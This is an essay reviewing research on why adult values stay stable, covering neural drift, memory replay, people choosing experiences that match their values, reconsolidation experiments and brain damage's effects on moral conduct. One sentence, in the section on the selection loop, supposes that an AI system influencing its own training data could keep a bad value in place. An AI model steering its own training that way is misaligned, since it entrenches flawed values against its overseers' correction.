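Drift is weaker evidence for rebuilding than it first appears, because neurons can change their responses while their synapses stay the same. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) attributes much of the drift to changes in excitability, which is how readily a neuron fires. When a neuron in the paper's model becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, and they start responding to signals it used to handle. Some neurons stop responding and others change what they respond to most, but the network's output stays accurate. In a simulated network of 2,592 neurons, small random changes in excitability produced drift similar to what experimenters had recorded in several parts of the brain.

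If Haimerl and Machens are right, the synapses that store a memory could be well protected even while the activity they produce drifts. Their model predicts that a neuron's preferred stimulus can shift only within a limited range, because its synapses don't change. In a comparison model with noisy changes to synapses, the preferred stimulus could eventually shift to any other. Recordings from the motor cortex fit the limited range better. Researchers still observe the turnover of spines directly, but it may be a separate process from drift.

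Yuan and colleagues suggest that some drift comes from changes in how an animal looks at things. They tracked the gaze of 14 adults who viewed images in six sessions over about three weeks, with some images appearing in every session. The further apart two sessions were, the more a person's gaze differed between them. Yuan and colleagues then dimmed the parts of each image that the person had looked at less and fed the dimmed images to an artificial network that imitates the visual system. The network's activity also differed more between sessions that were further apart, although its weights never changed. Changes in gaze could therefore be enough to produce drift, but the study didn't record brain activity, so it can't show how much of the drift in real brains comes from gaze.

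Researchers also disagree about whether the neurons that receive drifting signals have to adapt. In Haimerl and Machens' model, the receiving neurons don't have to. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026) cites growing evidence that drift also affects the parts of neural activity that carry the relevant information. If so, the receiving neurons would need to keep relearning what the signals mean. The paper's simulated network does this, but only by comparing its output with a correct target. Godin and Thivierge present the network as an abstraction, and it is hard to see where a brain would get the correct target for a value.

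### What replay would need to preserve a value

To preserve a value, the brain would have to replay judgements as well as events. Suppose a woman found a wallet and returned it. Replaying the street and the wallet might help her remember that day, but to maintain her honesty, the replay would also have to include her judgement that keeping the money would be wrong. Similarly, the two-weight network can't be trained on the input (1, 1) without its target of 1. The brain would also need to replay many different situations, since a value guides choices in all of them, and to do so before the pattern became too weak to reactivate.

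The judgement would also have to stay the same from one replay to the next. If the brain based it on the current value, replay would only preserve whatever change had already happened. Replay may itself revise what it reactivates. *Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain* (2025) reports that some ripples reactivate older patterns of activity, which gradually change to reflect recent waking experience. If values work this way, replay could slowly adapt them to the person's current life.

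The replay experiments described here found replay of recent and older memories in mice, and of previously seen items and a sequence of movements in people, but none found replay of a value. Researchers usually recognise replay by matching brain activity at rest with activity they recorded during a particular experience, and it isn't clear what activity they would record for a value as general as honesty.

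If the brain does rebuild its stored values, it may do so mostly while a person is awake rather than asleep. For example, a person who is tempted to lie but tells the truth reactivates both the value of honesty and the judgement behind it in a new situation. How often this happens depends on the company a person keeps and the work they do, which are partly their own choice.

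## Third explanation: people choose the experience that shapes them

Someone who values honesty will probably prefer honest friends, a partner who would mind being deceived and an employer who doesn't expect lies. If people generally choose their company, work and media this way, their daily lives keep reinforcing the values they already hold. Adults could then be quite easy to change and still change little, because they seldom encounter anything that would change them. On this view, much of the stability comes from self-selected experience, which is experience people have because of choices guided by their existing values.

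People have good reasons to choose surroundings that suit them. According to *Perceived Value Similarity With Important Others*, people have more chances to act on their values in a setting where others share them. Shared values also make relationships more satisfying, while different values can bring disapproval, and people who fit in may feel less inner conflict.

### Passive, evocative and active routes

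In *How People Make Their Own Environments* (1983), Scarr and McCartney proposed three routes by which people's genes influence which experiences they have. Plomin, a behavioural geneticist, describes the paper as one of the most cited in developmental psychology.

In the passive route, parents supply both the genes and the home. Parents who value tradition might pass on genes that incline a child the same way and take the child to church every week. In the evocative route, other people respond to what someone is like, so they confide more in a child who keeps secrets. In the active route, people choose their own surroundings, which Scarr and McCartney called niche-picking. They expected this route to matter more as children grow up and gain the freedom to choose.

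The theory is about genes, but values can guide choices in the same way. The active route matters most for adults. The passive route makes evidence about childhood harder to interpret. If religious adults mostly had religious childhoods, this doesn't prove that their upbringing made them religious, because their parents' genes could have influenced both the upbringing and their later religiousness.

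### A loop that slows change

A simple model shows how much difference selection could make. Suppose a value has strength $v$, and each step moves it a tenth of the way towards the person's average experience, $e$. A share $s$ of that experience matches the present value, and the rest reflects the average of the surrounding society, $m$:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,(e_t - v_t), \qquad e_t = s\,v_t + (1-s)\,m$$

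Each step therefore multiplies the gap between the person and society by $1 - 0.1(1-s)$. The table is for someone whose value starts at 8 in a society where the average is 4.

| Share of experience that matches the value | Value after one step | Steps for the gap to halve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.6 | About 7 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | About 14 |
| 0.9 | 7.96 | About 69 |
| 0.99 | 7.996 | About 693 |

All four people are equally changeable, since each moves a tenth of the way towards whatever they experience. But an observer who saw only their values would think the last person was about a hundred times as rigid as the first.

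The formula applies to good and bad values alike. Someone who admires cruelty and picks cruel friends will keep that value just as steadily, and an AI system that influences its own training data could maintain a bad value in the same way.

The loop also has no record of what the value used to be. Suppose $s$ is 0.9 and a bad year pushes the value from 8 down to 7. The person now chooses experience to match a value of 7, so their experience averages 6.7, and the value slips further, to 6.97, and never returns to 8. But Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes in adults' survey answers wear off.

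Real surroundings might explain this, because friendships, marriages and jobs last longer than a change of mood and so preserve a person's earlier values outside the brain. If 90% of the person's experience still reflects the value of 8 they held when they chose their friends and work, that experience as a whole averages 7.6 even after the bad year. The person's value then rises from 7 to 7.06 and keeps climbing towards 7.6.

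### Which comes first, the values or the setting

Police officers might value obedience because people who value it join the police, or because police work leads people to value it. Psychologists call the first process selection and the second socialization. A single survey of serving officers can't separate them, so researchers have to measure people's values as they enter a new setting and again later.

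In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues followed 39 police recruits in England. The recruits answered a values questionnaire in the second week of training, when they had been only in classrooms, and again nine months later, after they had worked alongside experienced officers. In the second week, they already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than 912 people of similar ages in a representative British survey. The recruits' average scores for these three values did not change significantly over the next nine months.

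Bardi and colleagues' test results imply a large initial difference, about 1.4 standard deviations across the three values combined, although the researchers call it small. Some of the difference may arise because the recruits and the general population answered different questionnaires. The sample was also too small to detect a slight effect of training.

The recruits' average score for security didn't change significantly either, but the correlation between their earlier and later scores was only 0.12, so their earlier ranking barely predicted their later one. Bardi and colleagues suggest that police work can make security either more or less important to officers, because they protect other people's safety and risk their own.

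The same researchers followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students from the start of their first year to the start of their third. The psychology students arrived caring more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students did. The gap was about one standard deviation across these three values, and this time both groups answered the same questionnaire. Neither group changed significantly on these values over the next two years.

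Students might have adjusted their values in the first few weeks of their courses, before the researchers reached them. To check, Bardi and colleagues questioned 107 prospective students 8 to 11 months before their courses began. These students were fairly sure of their subject. The future psychology students and future business students already differed in the same way.

The one hint of socialization was that psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more. But they may have become interested in management because their values had changed.

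These results are good evidence that people enter settings that suit their values, but much weaker evidence that settings can't change values, because a recruit whose values already suit police work has little reason to change them. A fair test would put people in settings that don't suit their values, but few people volunteer for such settings.

### How strongly people prefer agreeable information

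Selective exposure is the tendency to seek out information that supports what one already thinks. In 2009 the psychologist William Hart and colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined 91 earlier studies, with nearly 8,000 participants in total. In a typical experiment, participants gave their opinion on an issue and then chose which articles to read from a list of titles on both sides of it.

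People preferred information that agreed with their views by 0.36 standard deviations, choosing it about twice as often as information that challenged them. The preference was stronger when the issue touched on their values and weaker when they felt confident in their opinion. It reversed when the challenging information would help them reach a goal.

If two-thirds of all experience matched a person's values, the gap in the model would halve in about 20 steps, three times as many as with no selection but far fewer than 69. Preferring articles they agree with would therefore slow change in people's values only moderately, unless their friends, work and family were much more one-sided than their reading.

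Media habits outside the laboratory are mixed too. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption*, found that about one in seven Americans watch more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Committed supporters of one side seldom watch the other side's channels. But weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party make up more than half of these channels' audiences.

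### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

People's choice of experience can stabilise their values only if different experience would have changed them. The most direct test is to change what people see and check whether their values change too.

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tried this with regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. They recruited 763 people who watched Fox for an average of 14 hours a week, according to Lempinen (2022) in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*. They offered a random 40% of these viewers $15 an hour to watch its more liberal rival CNN for four weeks in September 2020. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The researchers quizzed them on the programmes to check that they were watching, and they answered an average of 12.4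 of 15 questions correctly, according to Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

Three days after the payments ended, the paid group was more likely than the others to support voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election. They rated President Trump 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", which usually runs from 0 to 100. Their agreement that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad was also 0.20 standard deviations lower. But their attitudes to policing, climate change and race were largely unchanged, and the researchers found no effect on how they voted.

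Two months later, most of the paid viewers had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions. Their old habits outlasted the change in their opinions and may have reversed it, which fits the idea that a way of life acts as a memory. Broockman and Kalla suggest that partisan coverage keeps renewing viewers' loyalties. But the effects of persuasion often fade anyway, and the researchers didn't randomly assign some viewers to stay with CNN, so the experiment can't show that returning to Fox caused the reversal.

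### Changing what Facebook users see

Three larger experiments on social media found even less change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 American Facebook users around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, the platform showed a random half of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what that half saw.

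The researchers measured eight outcomes, including how extreme people's views were and how they felt about the other party. None changed measurably, and the results were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People also partly counteracted the intervention. They saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to react to, comment on or share the ones they saw.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranking of posts with a feed that showed the newest first. The experiment included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). People with the new feed spent much less time on the platforms and, on Facebook, saw more content from moderate friends, but their political attitudes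 didn't change significantly over three months.

In the third experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, 2023) removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their attitudes didn't change significantly either.

### Whether the interventions were too weak

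If changing what people see barely changes what they think, selection can't be the main reason their views last. But the Facebook results don't count heavily against selection, because the experiments didn't change a large part of people's lives. Nyhan and colleagues point out that social media is a small part of most people's information, and the typical user's feed was only about 7% political content and 7% news.

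The loop model predicts a small effect. Suppose 90% of a person's experience matches their values and Facebook supplies a tenth of their experience. Nyhan and colleagues' intervention would lower the matching share from 90% to about 88%, and the gap would halve in 59 steps instead of 69. If each step takes a month, the gap would close by 3.5% during the experiment instead of 3.0%. For someone one standard deviation from the average, that difference is 0.005 standard deviations, while the smallest effect the study could reliably detect on feelings about the other party was 0.019. The model's inputs are guesses, but they show that the experiment could easily have found nothing even if selection were the main stabiliser.

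The media experiments also lasted only one to three months and measured mainly attitudes and beliefs rather than values. Bardi and colleagues note that earlier studies found meaningful changes in values over gaps of at least nine months. The experiments still suggest that choosing one channel or feed over another has little effect on values by itself. If selection keeps values stable, it probably does so mainly through larger choices, such as where to live and whom to marry.

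### Bennington College

The best-known study of a larger change began at Bennington, then a new women's college in Vermont. Most students came from wealthy, conservative families, while most teachers supported President Roosevelt's New Deal. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb, who taught there, measured the students' political attitudes from 1935 to 1939. Before the 1936 election, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, Alf Landon, compared with 43% of second-years and 15% of third- and fourth-years.

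Those figures compare different students, but Newcomb also followed individuals and found that many became more liberal at college. Students who were more involved in college life generally changed more, and those who stayed closely tied to their families changed less.

The change lasted. When Newcomb and colleagues contacted the women again in 1960 and 1961, about 60% had preferred the Democrat, John F. Kennedy, to Richard Nixon. In 1984, when most were in their sixties, they favoured the Democratic candidate by about three to one. Other college-educated women of their age favoured the Republican by about the same margin, according to a 1991 book by Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb.

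Newcomb thought the women had kept their new views partly by choosing husbands and friends who shared them. Women who moved back into conservative circles were more likely to return to conservative views. If this is right, socialization at college changed the women's views, and their choice of company then helped preserve the change for half a century.

The later part of that account is less certain. The most committed liberals were probably the most likely to marry liberals, and they might have stayed liberal whomever they married. The women were also at an age when political attitudes seem easiest to change, so their views may have settled as they got older. And Newcomb measured political attitudes, not values.

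### Moving to another country

Migration changes most of a person's daily experience at once, including work, friends, language and media. Bardi and colleagues followed 151 Poles who had moved to Britain, questioning them within three months of arrival and again 9 and 18 months later. Selection was visible in the first round, when the new arrivals already placed more importance on self-direction and stimulation, and less on power, security, conformity and tradition, than people of similar ages in Poland. All of these differences were in the direction of British values.

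This time the researchers also found signs of socialization. Their measure of the overall difference between the migrants and people in Britain fell from 0.31 soon after arrival to 0.26 at nine months and 0.16 at eighteen. This is a fall from about 1.6 to 1.1 standard deviations. At that rate the gap would halve in roughly two and a half years, which is fast for adult values.

Britain may not have caused all of this change. The study had no comparison group of Poles who stayed at home and answered the same questions three times. It also left out migrants who had returned to Poland, and they may have been the ones whose values fitted Britain least.

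Taken individually, only two of the ten values changed significantly, and neither change is clear evidence of British influence. Self-direction was close to the British average on arrival and then rose above it. Power started below the averages of both countries, so when it rose, it moved closer to both. The migrants may simply have been recovering from an unsettled first few months.

*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, by Bardi, Lee and colleagues, similarly found that the more life-changing events people had experienced, the more their values changed. Once the researchers accounted for these events, age was only a marginal predictor. Older adults' values may therefore be stable partly because their lives are more settled, although the Watergate research suggests that young people change more even when exposure is equal.

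Selection therefore seems to contribute to stability, mostly by keeping people in a way of life that suits them. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Fox viewers spent nearly six hours a week with a channel most of them distrusted, and their attitudes to policing and race hardly changed. Either something within them resisted the change, or the month was too short to produce it.

Changes that people don't choose would be a better test, because the people affected haven't selected surroundings that suit them. Bardi and colleagues recommend studying such changes. The selection view predicts large shifts in values after them, and the limited evidence on war and economic upheaval in Pop and David's analysis fits that prediction.

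## Whether recalling a memory or belief opens it to change

Acting on a value may help preserve it by reactivating it, but reactivation could also open it to change. In some experiments, a well-established memory becomes changeable for a few hours after recall and then has to stabilise again, a process called reconsolidation. If values work the same way, the values people use most would also be open to change most often.

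This poses a problem for the idea that the brain simply protects what it has stored. In the traditional view, a new memory is fragile for some hours, then consolidates and stays fixed. On that view, synapses that have become resistant to change shouldn't become changeable again just because an animal recalls the memory they store.

### A reminder followed by a drug

*Memory Reconsolidation or Updating Consolidation?* (2007) describes early evidence against the traditional view. In 1968, Misanin and colleagues trained rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock to the feet. A day later, they passed an electric current through the rats' brains, a treatment known to disrupt new memories. The rats kept their fear of the tone unless they had heard it again just before the current. Other researchers at first failed to repeat the result, and most neuroscientists ignored it for decades.

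Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux revived the idea in 2000 with a more precise experiment. They also trained rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a foot shock. The next day they played the tone without a shock, as a reminder, and then infused the drug anisomycin into the amygdala, a brain region essential for this kind of fear. Anisomycin stops cells from making new proteins, which a new memory needs to last. When the researchers played the tone again a day later, the treated rats spent much less time frozen in fear than rats that had not received the drug.

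The most important control group got the same training and drug but no reminder. These rats stayed afraid, so the drug alone did not erase the memory or leave them unable to show fear. The drug also had no effect if the researchers waited six hours after the reminder to give it, which suggests that the memory had stabilised again by then. The drug worked as well when the reminder came 14 days after training as when it came one day after. Nader adds in *Memory traces unbound* that the treated rats still showed fear in a test soon after the infusion and lost it only later. Blocking protein production after first-time learning has the same delayed effect.

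Even memories that no longer depend on the hippocampus can apparently become vulnerable when recalled. Nader describes rats that had learned to fear a box. Destroying the hippocampus 45 days later did not affect their fear, but if the rats first spent 90 seconds back in the box, the same operation removed it. The memory depended on the hippocampus again for about two days after the reminder.

Nader doubts that recall undoes the physical changes that store a memory, because reconsolidation is faster than building new synapses would be. The existing connections probably remain in place but need new proteins to stay stable. The brain could therefore still protect stored connections, as long as it renews the protection after each recall.

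### When a memory becomes changeable

Recalling a memory does not always make it vulnerable, or animals would often lose what they had learned. Researchers have proposed several conditions that limit the effect, including how long the reminder lasts. *Memory Reconsolidation or Updating Consolidation?* describes crabs that had learned to expect a threatening object overhead in a particular place. They went back there without the object, some for 5 minutes and others for 60, and all received a drug that blocks protein production. The 5-minute crabs lost the original memory. The longer visit would normally have taught crabs that the place was now safe, which is called extinction. In the 60-minute crabs, the drug blocked that new learning instead.

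Recall may open a memory to change only if the animal also has something new to learn. In one experiment, rats learned to find a platform hidden under water. A drug given after a later swim disrupted the memory in rats with three days of training but not in those with five, which presumably had little left to learn. In another experiment, the drug did not disrupt the memory after six days of training with the platform in the same place, but it did when the researchers moved the platform every day.

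A memory's age and strength also affect whether recalling it opens it to change. Some researchers could disrupt only recent memories, but Suzuki and colleagues found that older and stronger ones also became vulnerable after a longer reminder. By analogy, a value that someone has held for decades and often acts on, such as honesty, would be among the hardest to open to change, and an ordinary day of telling the truth would be unlikely to do so.

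Researchers have tested surprise more precisely in people than any other condition. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Sevenster and colleagues in which a picture came with a shock every second time it appeared. The next day, participants saw the picture without shocks and took propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline and related chemicals. A single showing didn't surprise them, because they expected the first to come without a shock, and their fear survived. Two showings produced one surprise, and the fear response fell sharply. Four showings produced several surprises, and the fear response survived.

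Stemerding and colleagues repeated this with 91 people and found no benefit from the single surprise. However, the two comparison groups didn't show the expected fear on the final day either, so the experiment could not properly test the drug. Such a narrow window makes the theory hard to refute, because a researcher who finds no effect can always say the reminder contained too much or too little surprise. The proposed conditions also conflict. *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a review favourable to reconsolidation, reports that several surprises weaken fear more than one does, although it discusses a behavioural method rather than a drug.

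### Whether the memory has really changed

An animal that no longer shows fear may still have the memory. On one rival account, the drug only interferes with retrieval. Nader reports that chicks treated after a reminder later recovered the memory, which fits this account. The rats in the box experiment did not recover theirs, even after researchers tried several methods that might have restored it.

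Another possibility is that the memory becomes tied to the drugged state. In *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) note that some animals regain a lost memory when they receive the drug again before the test, so the drug can't have destroyed the memory in those cases.

New learning is also a poor explanation for the loss of fear in Nader, Schafe and LeDoux's experiment. A rat that hears the tone without a shock learns that the tone may be safe, and this second memory can suppress the fear memory. A drug that blocks protein production should weaken the second memory and leave the rat more afraid, as it did in experiments with long reminders. New learning is a better explanation when the treatment after the reminder is itself safety training.

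The distinction would matter for values because a person who had lost a value would have to learn it again, while one who had only lost access to it might recover it in the right circumstances.

### Weakening fear in people

Anisomycin isn't safe to give to people, so Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet used propranolol instead in *Beyond extinction* (2009). They trained 60 people to fear a picture of a spider by pairing it with a shock. On the second day, 20 people took 40 mg of propranolol before seeing the picture once, 20 took a placebo before seeing it, and 20 took propranolol without seeing it. On the third day, the researchers measured how strongly people blinked at a sudden loud noise, because people startle more when they are frightened.

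In the placebo group, the feared picture still made people startle more than a control picture did. In the group that had taken propranolol with the reminder, this difference had disappeared, and unexpected shocks did not bring it back. People who took the drug without a reminder stayed afraid. All three groups still expected the shock about equally, so the drug had removed a bodily reaction without changing what people believed about the picture.

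Later results were less encouraging. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, repeated the procedure with 44 people, and it did not reduce their fear. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* also found no effect of propranolol after a reminder. In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, people who took propranolol reacted less to a picture they had been reminded of than to another feared picture, but comparison with the placebo group showed that fear of the second picture had risen and fear of the first had not fallen.

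Animal research has problems too. Some later experiments in rats, in which researchers injected drugs into the body instead of the amygdala, found no loss of fear after a reminder. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* reports evidence of publication bias, meaning that successful experiments were more likely to be published.

### Extinction after a reminder

In 2010, Schiller, Monfils and colleagues reported in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* that people could lose a fear without drugs. Participants learned that a coloured square came with a mild shock to the wrist on 38% of its appearances. The next day they had extinction training, in which they saw the square repeatedly without shocks. This normally suppresses fear only for a while. Twenty people saw the square once as a reminder 10 minutes before the training, 23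 saw it six hours before, and 22 had no reminder.

A day later, the square again made people in the last two groups sweat more than a control square did, but fear did not return in the 10-minute group. About a year later, the researchers gave 19 of the 65 participants four shocks to revive the fear. The fear returned in those from the other two groups, but not in the eight from the 10-minute group.

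Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, repeated the main comparison on a much larger scale. They tested 246 people and analysed 124, half with the reminder and half without. This gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, which is smaller than the original effect. Fear returned in both groups, slightly more in the reminder group (0.21 against 0.16 on their measure of sweating).

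The replication also uncovered serious problems in the original study, which reported 71 participants when the true number was 126. McIntosh and Chambers (2020), in *The three R's of scientific integrity*, explain that Schiller's team had excluded about half the people they enrolled, using their own judgement after seeing some of the data. When other researchers reanalysed the results, they found a pattern like the published one only with that selection of participants, and not when they applied the published exclusion rules or included everyone. McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the study should no longer count as evidence for the effect in people.

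A 2016 meta-analysis of the method, which Chalkia and colleagues describe, found a small to moderate benefit in people and no significant benefit for fear in animals. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 242 articles on fear that returns with time. In *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, they note that clinical trials have been slow to adopt non-drug treatments despite promising experimental data.

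Results with patients are mixed. The review *Mapping memory at scale* describes inconsistent outcomes from trials of propranolol for post-traumatic stress disorder. An earlier meta-analysis, *Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological reconsolidation-interfering strategies*, found that drugs given after a reminder reduced phobias and trauma symptoms by 0.71 standard deviations on average, but a single study had a disproportionate influence on that average. In *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, people with a fear of spiders showed lasting improvement only if they encountered a spider again within days of treatment, which suggests that what happens after a memory becomes changeable may matter as much as making it changeable.

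The evidence for reconsolidation is fairly good in animals that receive a drug directly in the brain, but weak for methods that are safe in people.

### From fear to beliefs and values

Most of this research concerns automatic fear, which depends heavily on the amygdala. Even the successful human experiments did not change what participants consciously knew. Elizabeth Phelps, one of Schiller's co-authors, told The Psychologist that all their participants still remembered that the square had been paired with a shock.

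Schiller and colleagues cite some experiments on memories of facts and events, in which new information after a reminder impaired an older memory or became mixed into it. This effect is milder than the loss of fear in rats. It might indirectly affect values, since someone who comes to remember a past lie as harmless has lost one reason to avoid lying.

None of the experiments described here tested an attitude or a value, so they give no direct evidence that recalling a value makes it changeable. Such a test would be hard to design because it would need a group that received the treatment without a reminder, as in the rat experiment. If the treatment were an argument against honesty, it would itself remind people of honesty. Researchers could use a drug instead, but propranolol did not change even a simple belief about shocks.

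Surveys suggest that everyday recall rarely changes values permanently. Adults are constantly reminded of their values, yet Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes in people's survey answers don't last. Either recall seldom makes a value open to change, or the value usually settles back to nearly what it was.

### How recall could stabilise a value

Recalling a memory can strengthen it as well as open it to change. Nader describes animals that had learned to avoid a shock and later went back to the training box. Those that went back briefly did better on a later test, while those that stayed longer did worse. A short reminder of a value might similarly reinforce it.

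In *The brain in motion*, Mau, Hasselmo and Cai (2020) suggest that a stable core of neurons may hold the broad features of a memory while other neurons keep changing to take in details. If values are stored this way, a person could revise their view of when a white lie is acceptable without caring less about honesty.

Another reason to expect stability, from the work of the psychologist Samuel Gershman, is that people interpret new evidence using what they already believe. In a model he developed with colleagues, the brain first infers whether a new experience has the same cause as an old one. If it does, the brain updates the old memory, but if the experience seems too different, the brain stores it separately. Someone who sees a lie turn out well may treat it as an exception and keep their general view of honesty.

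Gershman has also used probability theory to explain why strong beliefs survive bad news. A prediction usually rests on several beliefs, so when it fails, people can blame the one they trusted least. Suppose a woman believes that honesty strengthens friendships ($h$) and that she is tactful ($a$). She tells a friend an unwelcome truth, the friendship suffers, and she concludes that the two beliefs can't both be true. If they were independent beforehand, her new confidence in honesty is

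$$P(h \mid \text{not both}) = \frac{P(h)\,\bigl(1 - P(a)\bigr)}{1 - P(h)\,P(a)}$$

The table gives the result for three different starting points.

| Honesty helps, before | She is tactful, before | Honesty helps, after | She is tactful, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60% | 78% | 13% |
| 50% | 60% | 29% | 43% |
| 90% | 95% | 31% | 66% |

In the first row, her strong belief in honesty weakens only a little, because she can blame her lack of tact. The same event weakens her belief more in the second row, where she was already unsure about honesty. So a person can recall and update a strong belief and barely change it, even if the memory behind it was fully open to change.

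The third row shows the limit of this protection. She is almost certain that she was tactful, so she has little else to blame, and her confidence in honesty falls sharply. The same protection would work just as well for a harmful belief. A belief about what honesty achieves also differs from valuing honesty, and she might keep telling the truth even if she lost friends over it.

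## How brain damage changes personality and moral conduct

The drugs in memory experiments barely changed what people believed, but losing certain brain tissue can cause years-long changes in how an adult treats other people. Someone who has been considerate and reliable for decades may become tactless and careless after an injury or an operation, yet still do well on an intelligence test. Researchers can compare people who have lost different parts of the brain to find out which parts everyday conduct depends on, but it is harder to work out what has happened to a person's values.

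### A region that links choices to feelings

Most of this research is about the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. It lies at the bottom of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets and on the adjoining inner surfaces, where the two halves of the brain face each other. It sends nerve fibres to deeper regions that produce the bodily responses of emotion, such as sweating, and is strongly connected to the hippocampus. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) note in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that the region has no agreed borders, so two patients in the same study may have lost different tissue.

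The best-known patient is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar more than a metre long through his head. His doctor wrote that he became fitful, profane and impatient, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, found almost nothing to support the many later accounts that describe him as a drunken drifter, and Gage drove stagecoaches in Chile for years after the accident. The doctor's summary of the change is under 200 words long and nobody examined Gage's brain after he died, so his case can't tell us much about any one brain region.

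In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a much clearer case, an accountant known as EVR. He lost ventromedial tissue on both sides of his brain when surgeons removed a tumour at age 35. He had been prudent, but he now lost jobs because he was unreliable, and he went bankrupt in a risky business venture. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he also went through two divorces in two years and could take two hours to choose a restaurant. Yet he scored average or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence and attention. Eslinger and Damasio called his condition "acquired sociopathy". As *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* explains, people with the developmental form never learn acceptable behaviour, whereas EVR had practised it for most of his life.

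The label fits only part of what went wrong. Much of the harm fell on EVR himself, and he had trouble even with everyday choices, needing two hours to pick a restaurant. Schneider and Koenigs describe experiments in which patients with similar damage had unstable preferences even for foods and colours, and kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. In a gambling game with four decks of cards, healthy people gradually learn to avoid the two decks that lose money in the long run, and they start to sweat slightly before reaching for one. The patients kept choosing the losing decks and showed no such reaction. A person who can't keep track of what things are worth may still hold a value but fail to act on it.

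### Judging harm to other people

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested whether ventromedial damage also changes moral judgement. They gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people, and asked whether they would carry out a particular act in each. The groups did not differ significantly on the 18 scenarios without moral content, or on the 11 in which the harm was less direct, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one.

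The other 21 scenarios involved harming someone directly. Eight were easy to judge, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and all six patients rejected the act every time. In the remaining 13, the harm would serve a greater good, such as smothering one's baby to save several other people. The patients' odds of approving in these scenarios were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If healthy people approved of an act 20% of the time, the patients would approve of it about 54% of the time. The patients approved more often in all 13 scenarios, but the size of the difference is very uncertain because there were only six patients.

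Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew that harming people is wrong and that saving more lives is better, but without the usual horror at the harm, they favored whichever option saved more lives. On this reading, the patients had not become immoral, since saving lives is a value too, but they now gave it more weight relative to avoiding harm.

But blunted emotion can't be the whole explanation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, apparently out of anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that this game involves real money, while nobody has to act on an answer about a runaway boxcar. So we don't know what the patients would do in a real emergency.

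### Damage before a child has learned the rules

EVR had decades to learn how to treat people before his operation. In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults whose brains were damaged before they could learn much. One, a 20-year-old woman, was run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a 23-year-old man, had surgery to remove a frontal tumour at three months. Both seemed to recover well, but they grew up to lie, steal and sometimes assault people. They could not keep jobs and showed no remorse.

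The Iowa team had also studied more than 25 people whose prefrontal damage occurred in adulthood. These patients generally did not steal or attack anyone and mostly harmed their own interests. They could also still solve hypothetical moral problems. The two young adults had normal intelligence but treated moral problems mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. This suggests that people need prefrontal tissue to learn moral rules, but that an adult who has already learned them can state them without it.

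Two patients is a very small sample, and the man's damage was only on the right side and extended well beyond the ventromedial region. When Iowa researchers later assessed seven people with early prefrontal damage, five fitted the same general pattern, but one had no significant social or intellectual impairment. Schneider and Koenigs describe further evidence that early damage is worse. On moral dilemmas, people with early damage approved of more serious violations, including plainly self-serving violence, than people whose damage occurred in adulthood.

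### Knowing a rule and breaking it

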